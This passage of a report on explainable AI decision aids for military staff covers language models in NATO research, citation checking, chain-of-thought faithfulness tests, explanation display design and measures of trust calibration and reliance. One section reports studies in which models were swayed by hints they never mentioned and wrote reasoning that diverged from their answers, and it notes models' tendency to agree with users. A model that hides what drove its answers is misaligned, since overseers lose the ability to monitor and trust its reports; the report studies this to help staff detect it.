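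Withholding that answer also deprives staff of useful information if the aid is right more often than they are, as Kott and colleagues assume. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the better approach for some purposes, such as making decisions on a large scale. A reasonable compromise for planning would be to let staff propose and test their own ideas first, then show them the aid's ranking. This would still take the extra minutes, but staff would have their own view of the problem before they saw the ranking.

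The aid can also steer people without recommending anything, because it selects which hypotheses to highlight and which evidence to list. If it leaves out the correct hypothesis at the start, the user may never think of that hypothesis. Options that the software filters out should stay on the screen, as in Miller's prototype, which still shows the four unlikely conditions in ordinary type.

### Language models in NATO research

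A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing words that are likely to follow those before them. This lets a user request a plan in plain language and then ask for the reasons behind it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, discusses one such experimental system, COA-GPT, which generates several courses of action for staff to consider. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, acknowledges that such software could speed up operations and reduce the staff's workload. But he warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics and algorithmic output, drawing on Clausewitz and historical failures. His warning also applies to the brigade table, where an officer who concentrates on a difference of 0.01 may forget to consider what the three criteria leave out.

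Several STO groups are studying language models. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an exploratory team, SAS-HFM-ET-FM, which stressed that chatbots and similar software need accurate knowledge of military language and jargon. A Research Task Group, IST-207, follows the rapid advances in the private sector and how armed forces might apply them. According to Belgium's Royal Military Academy, another group, SAS-SCI-207, wants to develop a repeatable framework that all NATO nations could use to assess and compare models.

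The main STO meeting on the subject was IST-HFM-225, a specialists' meeting on military applications of generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or other content. It was held in Wachtberg, Germany, from 18 to 20 March 2025, according to the Royal Military Academy's *IST-HFM-225*. The organisers of IST-238, a 2026 meeting on the same subject, wanted to share knowledge through presentations and round-table discussions, and to help coordinate and start research within the STO, according to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists' Meeting on Military Applications of Generative AI*. Such meetings can show which military uses researchers are working on, but experiments are needed to test whether a language model's explanations are accurate, and the most useful ones come from civilian research.

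### Citations that a reader can check

A language model can cite sources to support what it writes, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites those passages.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, describes models with RAG as exceptionally good at producing quick overviews of long documents. The staff want to know how to verify that generated summaries meet the US intelligence community's standards, including traceability to the underlying sources. A related question, Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, warns that language models tend to invent facts and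 sources. Both pages set out problems for researchers and contain no measurements.

A fabricated source is fairly easy to detect because the link leads nowhere, but a real source that doesn't support the sentence is harder to notice. Suppose a summary cites report 12 for the claim that an enemy brigade left its depot on Tuesday, but the report only mentions vehicles near the depot that day. The citation looks fine until someone reads the report. The interface can make checking quicker by opening the report at the exact passage, beside the sentence.

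Testers can measure how often citations support the generated text, but they have to choose the right denominator. Suppose a summary contains 40 factual statements, the model gives a citation for 36 of them, and 30 of the cited passages support the statement. A supplier could truthfully report that 83% of the citations are correct (30 out of 36). An analyst would be more interested to know that 25% of the statements have no valid support (10 out of 40).

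Even perfect citations cover only what the summary contains. If another report says that the brigade is still in its depot and the summary omits it, every citation may be correct and the conclusion still wrong. The aid could list the documents that the search found but the summary doesn't cite, so that analysts could look through them for contradictions. In an alliance, a reader may also lack permission to open another nation's source, in which case she can see that it exists but can't check it.

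Despite these weaknesses, citations have the great advantage that they don't depend on how the model works. Even if the model wrote the sentence about the brigade first and found a suitable report afterwards, the analyst can rely on the report as long as it does show that the brigade left on Tuesday.

This is not true of the reasons a model gives for its own recommendation. Suppose it writes, "I recommend plan A because the coastal road can carry 60-tonne vehicles." Staff can look up the road's capacity, but no document can confirm that the model chose plan A for that reason.

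### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models now write out a line of reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This often improves the answer, and it reads like a record of how the model reached it, but it may not be a faithful one. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the text may contain reasons that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did. The study includes this warning in one of its instructions to the model. A headquarters could do the same, but it couldn't tell from the text alone whether the model had complied.

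Omissions are the easier failure to demonstrate. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and check whether the model switches to C and whether it mentions the remark. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that hints systematically influenced models that never mentioned them. Newer models trained to reason at length also omit hints. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

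A military prompt can easily contain a hint by accident. An officer who asks for a comparison of two plans may mention that the general likes plan A. If the model then recommends plan A and justifies it with a paragraph about road capacity, the staff may take this as independent support, even though the model has only repeated the general's opinion and added arguments for it.

Which text the staff see also matters. Reasoning models usually produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 12 models with publicly available weights. The questions came from two sets of multiple-choice exams, and each carried a misleading hint of one of six types, such as an appeal to the user's opinion or a clue in the metadata. The working text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong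 answer that the hint pointed to. As the title implies, the working text could include something that the answer left out.

Results ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. An armed force therefore can't assume that one model's result applies to another, and it should repeat the test whenever a supplier replaces the model. The study counted a case as influenced if the answer matched the hint, even if the model would have made the same mistake without it. The figures also cover only cases in which the hint apparently succeeded, so they don't show how often a model hides its reasons in ordinary use.

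Another group of tests changes the reasoning itself and observes what happens to the answer. Suppose a model has to decide which of two bridges can carry a 60-tonne tank. It writes that the west bridge can bear 50 tonnes and the east bridge 70, and chooses the east bridge. Testers can:

- stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer at once;
- insert a mistake, for instance by changing 70 tonnes to 40;
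- rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning;
- replace it with meaningless filler.

If the model still chooses the east bridge after the mistake or the filler, the written reasoning probably didn't determine its choice. If rephrasing changes the answer, the model was responding to the wording rather than the meaning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists tests of this kind, and researchers have tried several of them on Anthropic's Claude models. But a model that corrects the inserted mistake in writing will also choose the east bridge, and in that case its reasoning is working properly. Reasoning that the model didn't need isn't necessarily false either, since a model may be able to answer an easy question immediately and still give a correct justification.

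*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that written reasoning can be necessary for a model's answer on some tasks and have no bearing on it on others, depending partly on how difficult the task is. A supplier's demonstration on simple questions may therefore make the reasoning seem more or less important than it would be on a difficult plan.

*Lie to Me* reports that one comparison found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can follow what a model is doing from what it writes. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, so a headquarters cannot judge a model's reasoning only by checking it for false statements.

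Staff can run a simple version of the hint test themselves. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so they could submit the prompt 20 times with the remark about the general and 20 times without it. Suppose the model recommends plan A in 17 runs with the remark and 8 without it. The remark then seems to account for about 9 of the 17 recommendations. If the general's preference appears in only two of the 17 explanations, the explanations are leaving out something important.

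They can test a stated reason in the same way. If the model's explanation gives the road's capacity as the reason for recommending plan A, they can change the prompt so that the road carries only 30 tonnes. If the model still recommends plan A for 60-tonne tanks, either it did not use the capacity or another factor was also enough to produce the recommendation, just as either of two hot patches was enough for the thermal classifier. In both cases the explanation was at least incomplete.

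A later investigator could repeat these tests if the aid's stored record also includes the complete prompt, the retrieved documents and the model's settings. The working text is also worth keeping because it sometimes contains what the visible answer omits, but an inquiry should treat it only as a record of what the model wrote. To find out why the model recommended the plan, the investigator would do better to delete the general's preference from the prompt and run the model again.

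## Showing explanations to staff under time pressure

Even a faithful explanation is useless to an officer who has no time to read it. Developers must therefore decide when to show an explanation, how much of it to show before the user asks, what form to give it and which members of the staff should see it. The STO's work on these choices consists mainly of designs and position papers. The experiments below come from a review by an American committee.

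### Before, during or after the decision

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates explanations from *display transparency*, which lets a user follow in real time what a system is doing. On a frigate, a live display might show that an air-defence aid has lost one of its two radars and is still tracking an aircraft with the other. An explanation gives the reasons for something the aid has already done, such as classifying that aircraft as hostile.

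The committee believes that people in fast operations decide mainly from the live display. Explanations help them later by improving their mental model, or idea of how the system works. Long explanations have to wait for a quieter period, before a decision or in a review afterwards. This is expert judgement, but it is consistent with how little an operator can read with only eight seconds to act.

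An officer who learns in rehearsal that the aid classifies aircraft largely by speed can ask how it treats a fast business jet, and tighten its limits if she dislikes the answer. But if engineers retrain the model before she goes to sea, the explanation may be out of date.

An explanation can stop a staff member from accepting a wrong output only if she sees it while she is deciding. Reading it can do more harm than good, for instance if she misses a radio call or the aircraft comes within range. Afterwards there is time to show every detail, but it is too late to change that decision. Reviews can also mislead if staff look only at disasters. A weak radar return mentioned in an explanation will look like an obvious warning sign until someone checks how often the aid mentioned weak returns and was right.

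Researchers disagree about how to inform users about systems that continue to learn in use. Some want more information on the live display, because training can't keep users up to date with a changing system. Others think that people in combat are too busy to evaluate the system, so they must learn about it beforehand or in debriefings. The National Academies committee left this open as a research question. For a decision aid whose updates engineers control, a reasonable compromise is to tell users at the start of each watch what has changed since the last one, in a note that takes a few seconds to read, such as "New model since Tuesday, more false alerts over land."

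### Always on screen or on request

In *Delegation and transparency*, Christopher Miller (2014) argues that automation can't save users work if they have to know everything it does and why. He wants the user's instructions to determine what the system reports. If an officer told a decision aid to watch a sector for low-flying aircraft, it would report only those aircraft and anything that prevented it from watching, such as a failed sensor.

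*Human Autonomy Teaming* (Shively, 2017), NASA's contribution to the STO group on human-autonomy teaming (HFM-247), describes a design in which the user asks for explanations. A software agent sits between the operator and the automation. The operator can ask it to compare two options, or ask "Why?" and "What if?", and it answers with alternatives, predicted outcomes and reasoning. It also raises alerts without being asked. The model includes time pressure and information about the user as context, so the agent could in principle give a shorter answer to someone in a hurry. The automation works with "plays", each with goals, risks to those goals and ways to reduce the risks.

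According to the abstract of NASA's *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, the design should increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it isn't, so that people can focus their supervision where the automation needs it. But this was one nation's progress report on a model, with plans to test it and build a reusable agent, so the effect on trust was still an aim.

HFM-247 still listed explainable AI and continuous trust calibration as subjects for future research. In this design, an operator who trusts the automation too much has no reason to ask "Why?", so she gets the fewest explanations when she needs them most. To correct this, the agent would have to detect when her trust no longer matched its reliability, and keep doing so as both changed during the mission.

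Suppose a surveillance operator receives 200 alerts, 60 of them false, and asks for an explanation only when an alert looks odd to her. She does this for 40 alerts, 30 of them false, and spends less than seven minutes reading at ten seconds per explanation. But she accepts the other 30 false alerts without seeing an explanation, because they look normal. If the aid showed her an explanation for every alert, she would spend 33 minutes reading and would probably start to skip them.

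A sensible default is to show one line of explanation with every alert, such as the movement that triggered it, and keep the rest one click away. When the next step is irreversible, the aid could show more before it accepts the user's confirmation. These are design judgements. The National Academies committee lists the choice between continuous, sequential and on-demand information among the questions that still need research. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a thesis from Delft, starts from the observation that nobody yet understands well what agents should disclose unasked and what they should clarify.

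More information can also help. The committee describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people could accept or reject an agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic information improved correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Also adding the agent's uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad recommendations, improving correct rejection by 14% but correct acceptance by only 2%.

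In that experiment and several others, participants did not report a higher workload when they received more information. But information about uncertainty increased workload in a study by Kunze and colleagues, and other research found that too much information could harm the performance of people with certain personality types. Besides asking users how busy they felt, a project should measure how long they take and what they neglect in the meantime, because an operator who doesn't feel overloaded may still miss a radio call.

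### Text, picture or interactive display

Text can express a cause, an exception or a condition. "Hostile, because it turned towards us after the warning, unless it is avoiding the storm" would be very hard to draw. An officer can also read text out over the radio and copy it into a log. When text explanations fail, it is usually because they are too long. Early expert systems explained their conclusions by listing the rules they had applied, and the National Academies report borrows the word "soliloquies" for explanations that go through every step of the machine's reasoning. Such explanations tell people more than they want to know, sometimes in terms they don't understand.

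Text can also mislead staff by sounding right. The committee draws on Lee and See's model of trust, in which a system that talks like a pilot can earn the trust people give to pilots, whatever it says. This is a particular problem with language models, which can write a bad plan in perfect staff English. A tired planner can't tell from the familiar headings and abbreviations whether the fuel calculation is correct.

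Pictures are quicker to read than text, at least for anything with a position. The committee notes that designers generally recommend simple, integrated graphics, but says more research is needed on realistic military tasks. Pictures often mislead by being too precise. If an aid draws a convoy's expected position in an hour as a single symbol on a road, an officer may plan an attack on that spot, although the convoy could be anywhere along a 20-kilometre stretch. Shading that whole stretch would be more accurate.

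The evaluator of IST-178, another STO meeting, found that aids should display confidence in the data and the conditions of use. For example, "one camera, image two hours old" describes the data behind a particular output, while "not tested in snow" applies to any output the aid produces in winter. An aid may assign a high probability to its label even when the data and conditions justify little confidence in it.

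The National Academies report divides uncertainty further, following Endsley and Jones, and the convoy illustrates their four levels:

- The image may be old or blurred, which is uncertainty about the data.
- The vehicles may be fuel trucks or missile launchers, which is uncertainty about what the data means.
- The convoy may turn off at the next crossroads, which is uncertainty about the future.
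- Destroying a bridge may fail to stop it, which is uncertainty about the decision.

A single figure of 60% would combine these uncertainties, and the officer wouldn't know what to do about it. A new photograph could settle whether the vehicles are launchers, but it can't show which way they will turn. An explanation that names the largest uncertainty is therefore more useful to her than a precise total. Four separate gauges would crowd most screens, so the aid should probably show the largest uncertainty and keep the others available.

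Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that the format a display uses to express confidence also significantly changed how long people took to decide. In a 1990 study by Selcon, people took longer when the system's confidence levels were high, the opposite of what a designer would probably expect. Both studies are old, but they are a good reason to time users with the actual display.

*Visual analytics* combines analysis software with interactive graphics so that users can explore data instead of just looking at a result. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for IST-210 by Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues, proposes making it the main channel between people and AI. An analyst would see a summary, drill down into the details, trace where the data came from and return to the summary. The screen would show which sources the aid gave priority, which patterns it detected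 and how it reached its conclusion. The paper represents a multinational position, with seven authors from six nations and a NATO agency, but it reports no trial.

Lavigne and colleagues give an example from cyber defence, where detection software often raises an alert that contains only the suspicious item, such as a network address, without context. A defender then has to work out which computer contacted the address, who uses that computer and whether this has happened before. The researchers advise designers to settle four things before drawing anything: what information the picture needs to show, what the user is looking for, what she wants to achieve, and what conclusions the picture supports. The last is easy to forget. For example, a defender who sees a map of alerts by country may conclude who is attacking, when the map only shows where the last computer in the chain is located.

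Surprisingly, the paper also describes explanations for end users as "often only a necessary crutch". It argues that users would rather have a tool they can rely on, and that explaining an unreliable model is no substitute for fixing it. It makes an exception for complex, high-stakes decisions, where being able to question the AI can save lives, provided that the designers planned for this from the start. This is a useful corrective, though even a reliable tool will sometimes be wrong, and the user may then have only the explanation to go on.

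The most obvious problem with interactive displays is that an analyst may still be exploring when the deadline passes. She can also stop wherever she likes, so if she expects an attack in the north, she may keep opening layers until she finds something that supports her view and then close the tool. A chatbot in the same interface could make this worse, because language models tend to agree with their users, as Lavigne and colleagues warn. This is another reason to put contrary evidence on the first screen.

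They leave how to display uncertainty as an open research challenge. They hope a clear display will increase people's confidence in the results, but when the uncertainty is large, a good display should lower that confidence.

### One user or a whole staff

Lavigne and colleagues want AI tools to tailor explanations to each user's knowledge. They point out that a forensic analyst and a system administrator need different information about the same cyber alert. The analyst may want the complete sequence of events, while the administrator needs to know which machine to disconnect.

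Doubts can disappear as information moves up the chain of command. An analyst's screen might read "probably artillery, one camera, partly hidden by trees". The summary for her superior might read "probably artillery", and the commander's map might show only an artillery symbol. The commander then lacks the information that should have made him hesitate. A specification can prevent this by requiring every version of the output to include the main caveat, even if the commander's version has room for only three words.

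Showing everyone the same explanation avoids that problem and gives the staff something definite to discuss, but it also makes their agreement look like independent confirmation. Suppose three officers each tell the commander that a village is in enemy hands. If each judged the matter independently and was wrong 20% of the time, all three would be wrong in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three accepted the output of an aid with the same error rate, they would all be wrong in 20% of cases. The commander can't tell these situations apart by counting how many officers agree. He needs to know which of them looked at other sources, and for an important decision he could ask one of them to form a view before opening the aid.

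Some explanations should go to specialists who monitor the AI, rather than to the commander or the analyst. Lavigne and colleagues propose doing this monitoring from a security operations centre, the office that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Users are busy with their own work, and developers may not know, or be allowed to know, how the armed forces use their product. The centre's specialists could watch for changes in the input data, trace the cause of odd behaviour, and restore an earlier version of the model if necessary. Their screens would show how the organisation's goals and hazards are connected to its tasks, data streams and model components, so the specialists could see which missions a faulty model affects.

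This would relieve users of a job they can't do well. An operator who sees one strange track can't know that the aid has been making similar mistakes on four other ships. But the centre can't judge the single track either, and what it knows only helps her if it reaches her in time, so the arrangement needs a quick way to put a warning on her screen and somebody with the authority to do so. Lavigne and colleagues also suggest that displays show who is accountable and who has the authority to decide, which seems especially useful when several people are viewing the same recommendation.

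Researchers still know little about how explanations affect groups. The National Academies committee found that group dynamics, distributed responsibility and the place where decisions are made remain largely unexplored. This is a serious gap for headquarters because staff there rarely make decisions alone.

### Two tempos in one system

Staff often need a quick answer now and a better one later. In *Big Data Solutions on Tactical Infrastructure*, Langleite, Opland and Johnsen describe a prototype from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that handles data at both speeds. They took the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, logical thinking. The prototype's speed layer uses only current data and has to react within seconds, while its batch layer uses all the data collected so far and may work for hours.

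The prototype is much simpler than this suggests. Small sensors send in weather readings, the speed layer extracts the current temperature, and the batch layer calculates the average of all readings. The prototype contains no trained models, produces no explanations and has not been tested with military users. It shows that free software can run both layers on an ordinary desktop computer, where the software used 3.5 of 16 gigabytes of memory while idle. Langleite and colleagues give no figures for the system under load, and generating explanations with LIME would add a good deal of load.

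The paper argues for using less explainable methods for immediate purposes and keeping more explainable ones for higher-level decisions. People in a hurry also act on intuition, and others accept this, so they may accept it from a computer too. For some systems, statistics on past performance might be enough explanation, but someone must still be able to defend the decision to use the system, even after it has failed.

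This approach could produce two explanations of the same alarm from a chemical weapons sensor, one of the uses being considered for later work. Within seconds, soldiers would see "nerve agent, sensors 3 and 4, wind from the west" and put on their masks, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false. An hour later, the headquarters would receive a fuller account that compared the readings with the weather, the sensors' history of false alarms and reports from neighbouring units, to help the staff decide whether to move a whole battalion.

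The division works well here because the urgent action is also harmless. In air defence, however, the most urgent decision may be to fire a missile. Speed alone can't justify a less explainable method there, so the argument for one has to rest on testing and on limits that officers set in advance.

The Norwegian paper also describes a problem that designers of interactive displays could easily overlook. Radio links between units in the field are slow and often break, so the paper proposes processing data close to the sensors and sending on only the important events. Headquarters then receives the alarm without the readings behind it, and an officer who tries to examine them may find nothing. The unit should therefore send the short explanation with the alarm and keep the raw data until the connection returns.

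### What users must learn first

No screen can supply everything a user needs to interpret an explanation. Suppose an air-defence aid explains a warning with the words "no transponder signal", and the observation is correct. How strongly this suggests a hostile aircraft depends on how many harmless aircraft also have no signal. Of 1,000 aircraft, 50 might be hostile, 45 of them without a signal. Over open sea, perhaps 2% of the 950 harmless aircraft, or 19, also have no signal, so 45 of the 64 aircraft without a signal (70%) are hostile. Near a coast where mountains block the signals of 40% of harmless aircraft, or 380, only 45 of the 425 aircraft without a signal (11%) are hostile.

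The explanation is identical in both places and equally faithful to the model. An officer who hasn't learned about the mountains will read it as strong evidence everywhere. She can't work out the percentages during an attack, so she has to know beforehand that this reason counts for little near that coast.

Training should also cover what an explanation means, such as whether a bright patch on a heat map was necessary for the output or merely sufficient. Users need to know which sources the aid has no access to, such as radio calls or another ship's orders, because its explanations will not include them. They also need practice with wrong outputs, because users who see only cases in which the aid is right learn to find all its explanations convincing. If the instructor includes wrong outputs and reveals the truth after each answer, users can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

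The National Academies committee wants research on displays that warn users when an aid is operating outside its limits, but it notes that a system may not detect when this happens. An aid trained without winter images may report complete confidence in its classification of a snow-covered tractor and give a tidy explanation. Until aids can detect such cases reliably, users have to notice them.

The committee also warns that training time may be short and that systems that learn will keep changing in ways their users' mental models don't reflect. After an update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and pick out those where the two disagree, so that users can review these instead of repeating the whole course. If the versions disagree in 30 cases out of 1,000, an operator who spends a minute on each can review them all in half an hour and see where her experience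 with the old version no longer applies.

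## Testing whether an explanation calibrates trust

Testers have to use cases with known answers to find out whether an explanation helps users catch an aid's mistakes. They can record what users think of the aid and how they use its outputs. IST-141, an STO task group on visual analytics, calls these subjective and objective measures, respectively. Most of the detailed methods below come from researchers outside the STO, and *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered AI* lists assessment among NATO's remaining research challenges.

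### What users report

*Explanation satisfaction* is a user's own rating of how clear, sufficient or useful an explanation is. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published a short scale for it in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). In the current version, from *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), users work with the system and then rate seven statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Three of the statements are that the explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete and is useful to the user's goals.

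The evidence behind the scale is thin. At a meeting organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The published scale has eight five-point items, for a maximum of 40, so the raters presumably used a different version. The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, so this was an easy test. It also didn't measure whether satisfied people make better decisions.

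*Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that people may feel satisfied even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The 2018 version had an eighth statement, that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the software. This statement came closest to trust calibration, but it recorded only whether users believed they could make that judgment, and the 2023 version omits it.

Users rate how strongly they agree with the eight statements in the companion trust scale, including that the tool's outputs are very predictable and that they can count on it to be correct all the time. A higher score is not always better. If a tool errs in one case out of five, a user who strongly agrees that they can count on it to be correct all the time trusts it too much.

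To measure calibration, testers need to express trust in the same units as reliability. They can ask users after each output how likely it is to be right, then calculate two figures:

overall gap = |average stated trust − share of outputs that are right|

separation = average trust in right outputs − average trust in wrong outputs

Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100. One analyst gives every output an 80% chance of being right. Another gives the right outputs an average chance of 86% and the wrong ones 56%, which also averages 80% over all cases. Both have an overall gap of zero, but the first has a separation of zero and the second has a separation of 30 points, because only the second has some sense of which outputs to doubt.

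Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because most scales treat it as a fixed state and testers usually apply them once, at the end. Trust can collapse after a conspicuous mistake and be hard to restore. If the aid's first output happens to be wrong, a single rating at the end may reflect that early mistake more than the explanation, so testers should also vary the order of cases between users.

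### What users understand

Tests can also measure how well users understand an aid. In a prediction task, users see a new case and say what the aid will output, how confident they are and why. In another task, testers plant mistakes in an explanation and users try to find them. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, since different methods may give different results. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. They suggest giving such tasks to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants instead of everyone, because the answers take a long time to analyse.

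Scores for how well analysts predict an aid's output can be misleading when the aid is usually right. If the aid labels 80 of 100 cases correctly, a good analyst who knows nothing about how it works can predict 80 of its outputs by always choosing the correct label. Testers should therefore score the 20 wrong outputs separately. An analyst who can predict that the aid will mistake a muddy tractor for a tank has learned something about the aid that could help her at work.

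Even good understanding doesn't guarantee good decisions. An analyst may know that the aid is weak on muddy vehicles but miss the mud when she has twenty seconds per image. Conversely, Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people controlled a simulated factory well despite a limited or even incorrect idea of how it worked.

### What users do

An officer can distrust a decision aid and still follow it because she has no time to do anything else, so testers have to observe directly whether officers rely on it.

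*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users changed their answer after seeing its advice. None of these measures is enough on its own to show that reliance was appropriate. For example, users could agree with an AI in 80% of cases by accepting all its correct outputs and rejecting the rest, or by accepting four out of five at random.

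It is more informative to count right and wrong outputs separately:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Either can improve at the other's expense. To see whether users have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, testers can borrow *d-prime* (d′) from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

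Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A user who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she accepts 10% of them or 90%. The formula gives no finite value if someone accepts all or none of the outputs in a group. The usual fix is to add half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total.

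*Joint accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct when the person and the aid work together. Of these measures, it is the closest to what a headquarters wants, but it depends on how often the aid is right in the test.

### A test of two explanations

Suppose analysts must classify 100 vehicles as military or civilian, with an aid that is right in 80 cases. With only two options, an analyst who rejects a wrong output gives the right answer. The test compares the aid's output alone with the same output accompanied by one of two kinds of explanation, X or Y. All the figures are invented averages.

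| | No explanation | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 77 | 86 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.81 |

For Y, d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.3), or 1.282 + 0.524.

With explanation X, the analysts accept more outputs and make three more correct decisions, but they are worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Their accuracy rises only because most outputs are right, so accepting one is usually the correct decision. If they had accepted 72 right outputs while keeping their original d′ of 0.84, they would have accepted about 13 wrong ones and made about 79 correct decisions. Telling them to trust the aid a little more might have worked better than explanation X.

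X's advantage would disappear with a less reliable aid. If the analysts kept accepting right and wrong outputs at the same rates and the aid were right in only 50 cases, they would make 65 correct decisions without an explanation, 57.5 with X and 80 with Y. X reduces the number of correct decisions whenever the aid is right less than about 71% of the time. With the original aid, X prevents eight wrongful rejections and causes five wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrongful acceptance is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

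The aid alone would make 80 correct decisions, and only the analysts with explanation Y do better. An armed force may still have good legal and ethical reasons to keep a person in charge, but it should know that with explanation X this means three fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

Satisfaction could rise equally under explanations X and Y, for instance from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5. Both lead the analysts to accept eight more right outputs, and both may seem clear and complete. Analysts who never learn the correct answers cannot tell that X also led them to accept five more wrong outputs.

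### The judgement before the advice

The table doesn't show why the analysts accepted wrong outputs. Some may have given up a correct answer because of the aid, while others would have made the same mistake without it. Testers can separate these cases by asking for a judgement before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the user and the aid already agree.

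Suppose the analysts in the invented test were right in 70 cases before they saw any advice:

| First judgement and aid's output | Cases | Followed aid, no explanation | Followed aid, X | Followed aid, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Analyst wrong, aid right | 22 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Analyst right, aid wrong | 12 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Without an explanation, the analysts accepted ten wrong outputs, but they had already made the same mistake in eight of these cases, so the aid misled them only twice. An over-reliance rate of 50% therefore overstates the harm its advice did.

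Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that use only the disagreements, and ten of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis take this approach:

relative AI reliance = changes to the aid's right answer / cases where the user was wrong and the aid right

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept / cases where the user was right and the aid wrong

Relative AI reliance rises from 27% (6 of 22) without an explanation to 64% with either X or Y. Relative self-reliance is 83% (10 of 12) without an explanation, 42% with X and 92% with Y. X therefore makes analysts more likely to change their answers, whether or not they should.

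But the two measures leave out a benefit of Y. In three of the eight cases where the analyst and the aid made the same mistake, the explanation led her to reject their shared answer. This might happen if a heat map shows that the aid relied on mud, and she realises that she did too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion, so these mistakes are probably among the hardest to catch. Testers should report these cases separately.

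In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of over-reliance. Under explanation X, the analysts do worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they should follow the aid more, but 15 of their 23 mistakes come from accepting wrong outputs, which suggests that they should follow it less. The usual definition also relies on hindsight. An officer who accepts an output that is 95% likely to be right, with no evidence against it, has made a sensible decision even if the output turns out to be wrong.

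Guo and colleagues therefore split the loss of accuracy into two parts. One comes from following the aid too often or too rarely when it disagrees with the user, and the other comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, an analyst who always chose correctly between her own first answer and the aid's would get 92 vehicles right. Without an explanation, the analysts follow the aid in 8 of the 34 disagreements and get 74 right. If they had followed it in the best 8 cases, they would have got 78 right. They therefore make 18 fewer correct decisions than the ideal, 14 because they follow the aid too rarely and 4 because they follow it in the wrong cases.

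With explanation X, they follow the aid in 21 disagreements, one short of the ideal 22. At that rate they could make at most 91 correct decisions, and they make 77. They now lose one decision by following the aid too rarely and 14 by following it in the wrong cases. This calculation sets a high standard because it assumes that the images contain enough information to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues use as their standard the best result a perfectly rational person could expect from the information available, which is usually lower. The calculation also doesn't fit Y, whose users sometimes reject an answer that they and the aid had both given.

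Asking participants for a first judgement may itself reduce over-reliance, as similar measures did slightly in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. Such a test may therefore make the aid look safer than it will be in a headquarters where the output appears at once. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first judgement, and four showed the advice immediately, including some that did both. A military trial could give a smaller group the advice immediately and check whether they accept more wrong outputs.

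### Setting up the trial

A useful trial has four groups of users. One works without an aid, one sees only the aid's output, one also sees its confidence score, and one sees the output with an explanation. The confidence-score group is important because a score is easy to produce and quick to read. If it raises d′ as much as the explanation does, the project doesn't need to pay for explanations. Testers should also calculate the aid's score by itself on the same cases, which requires no participants.

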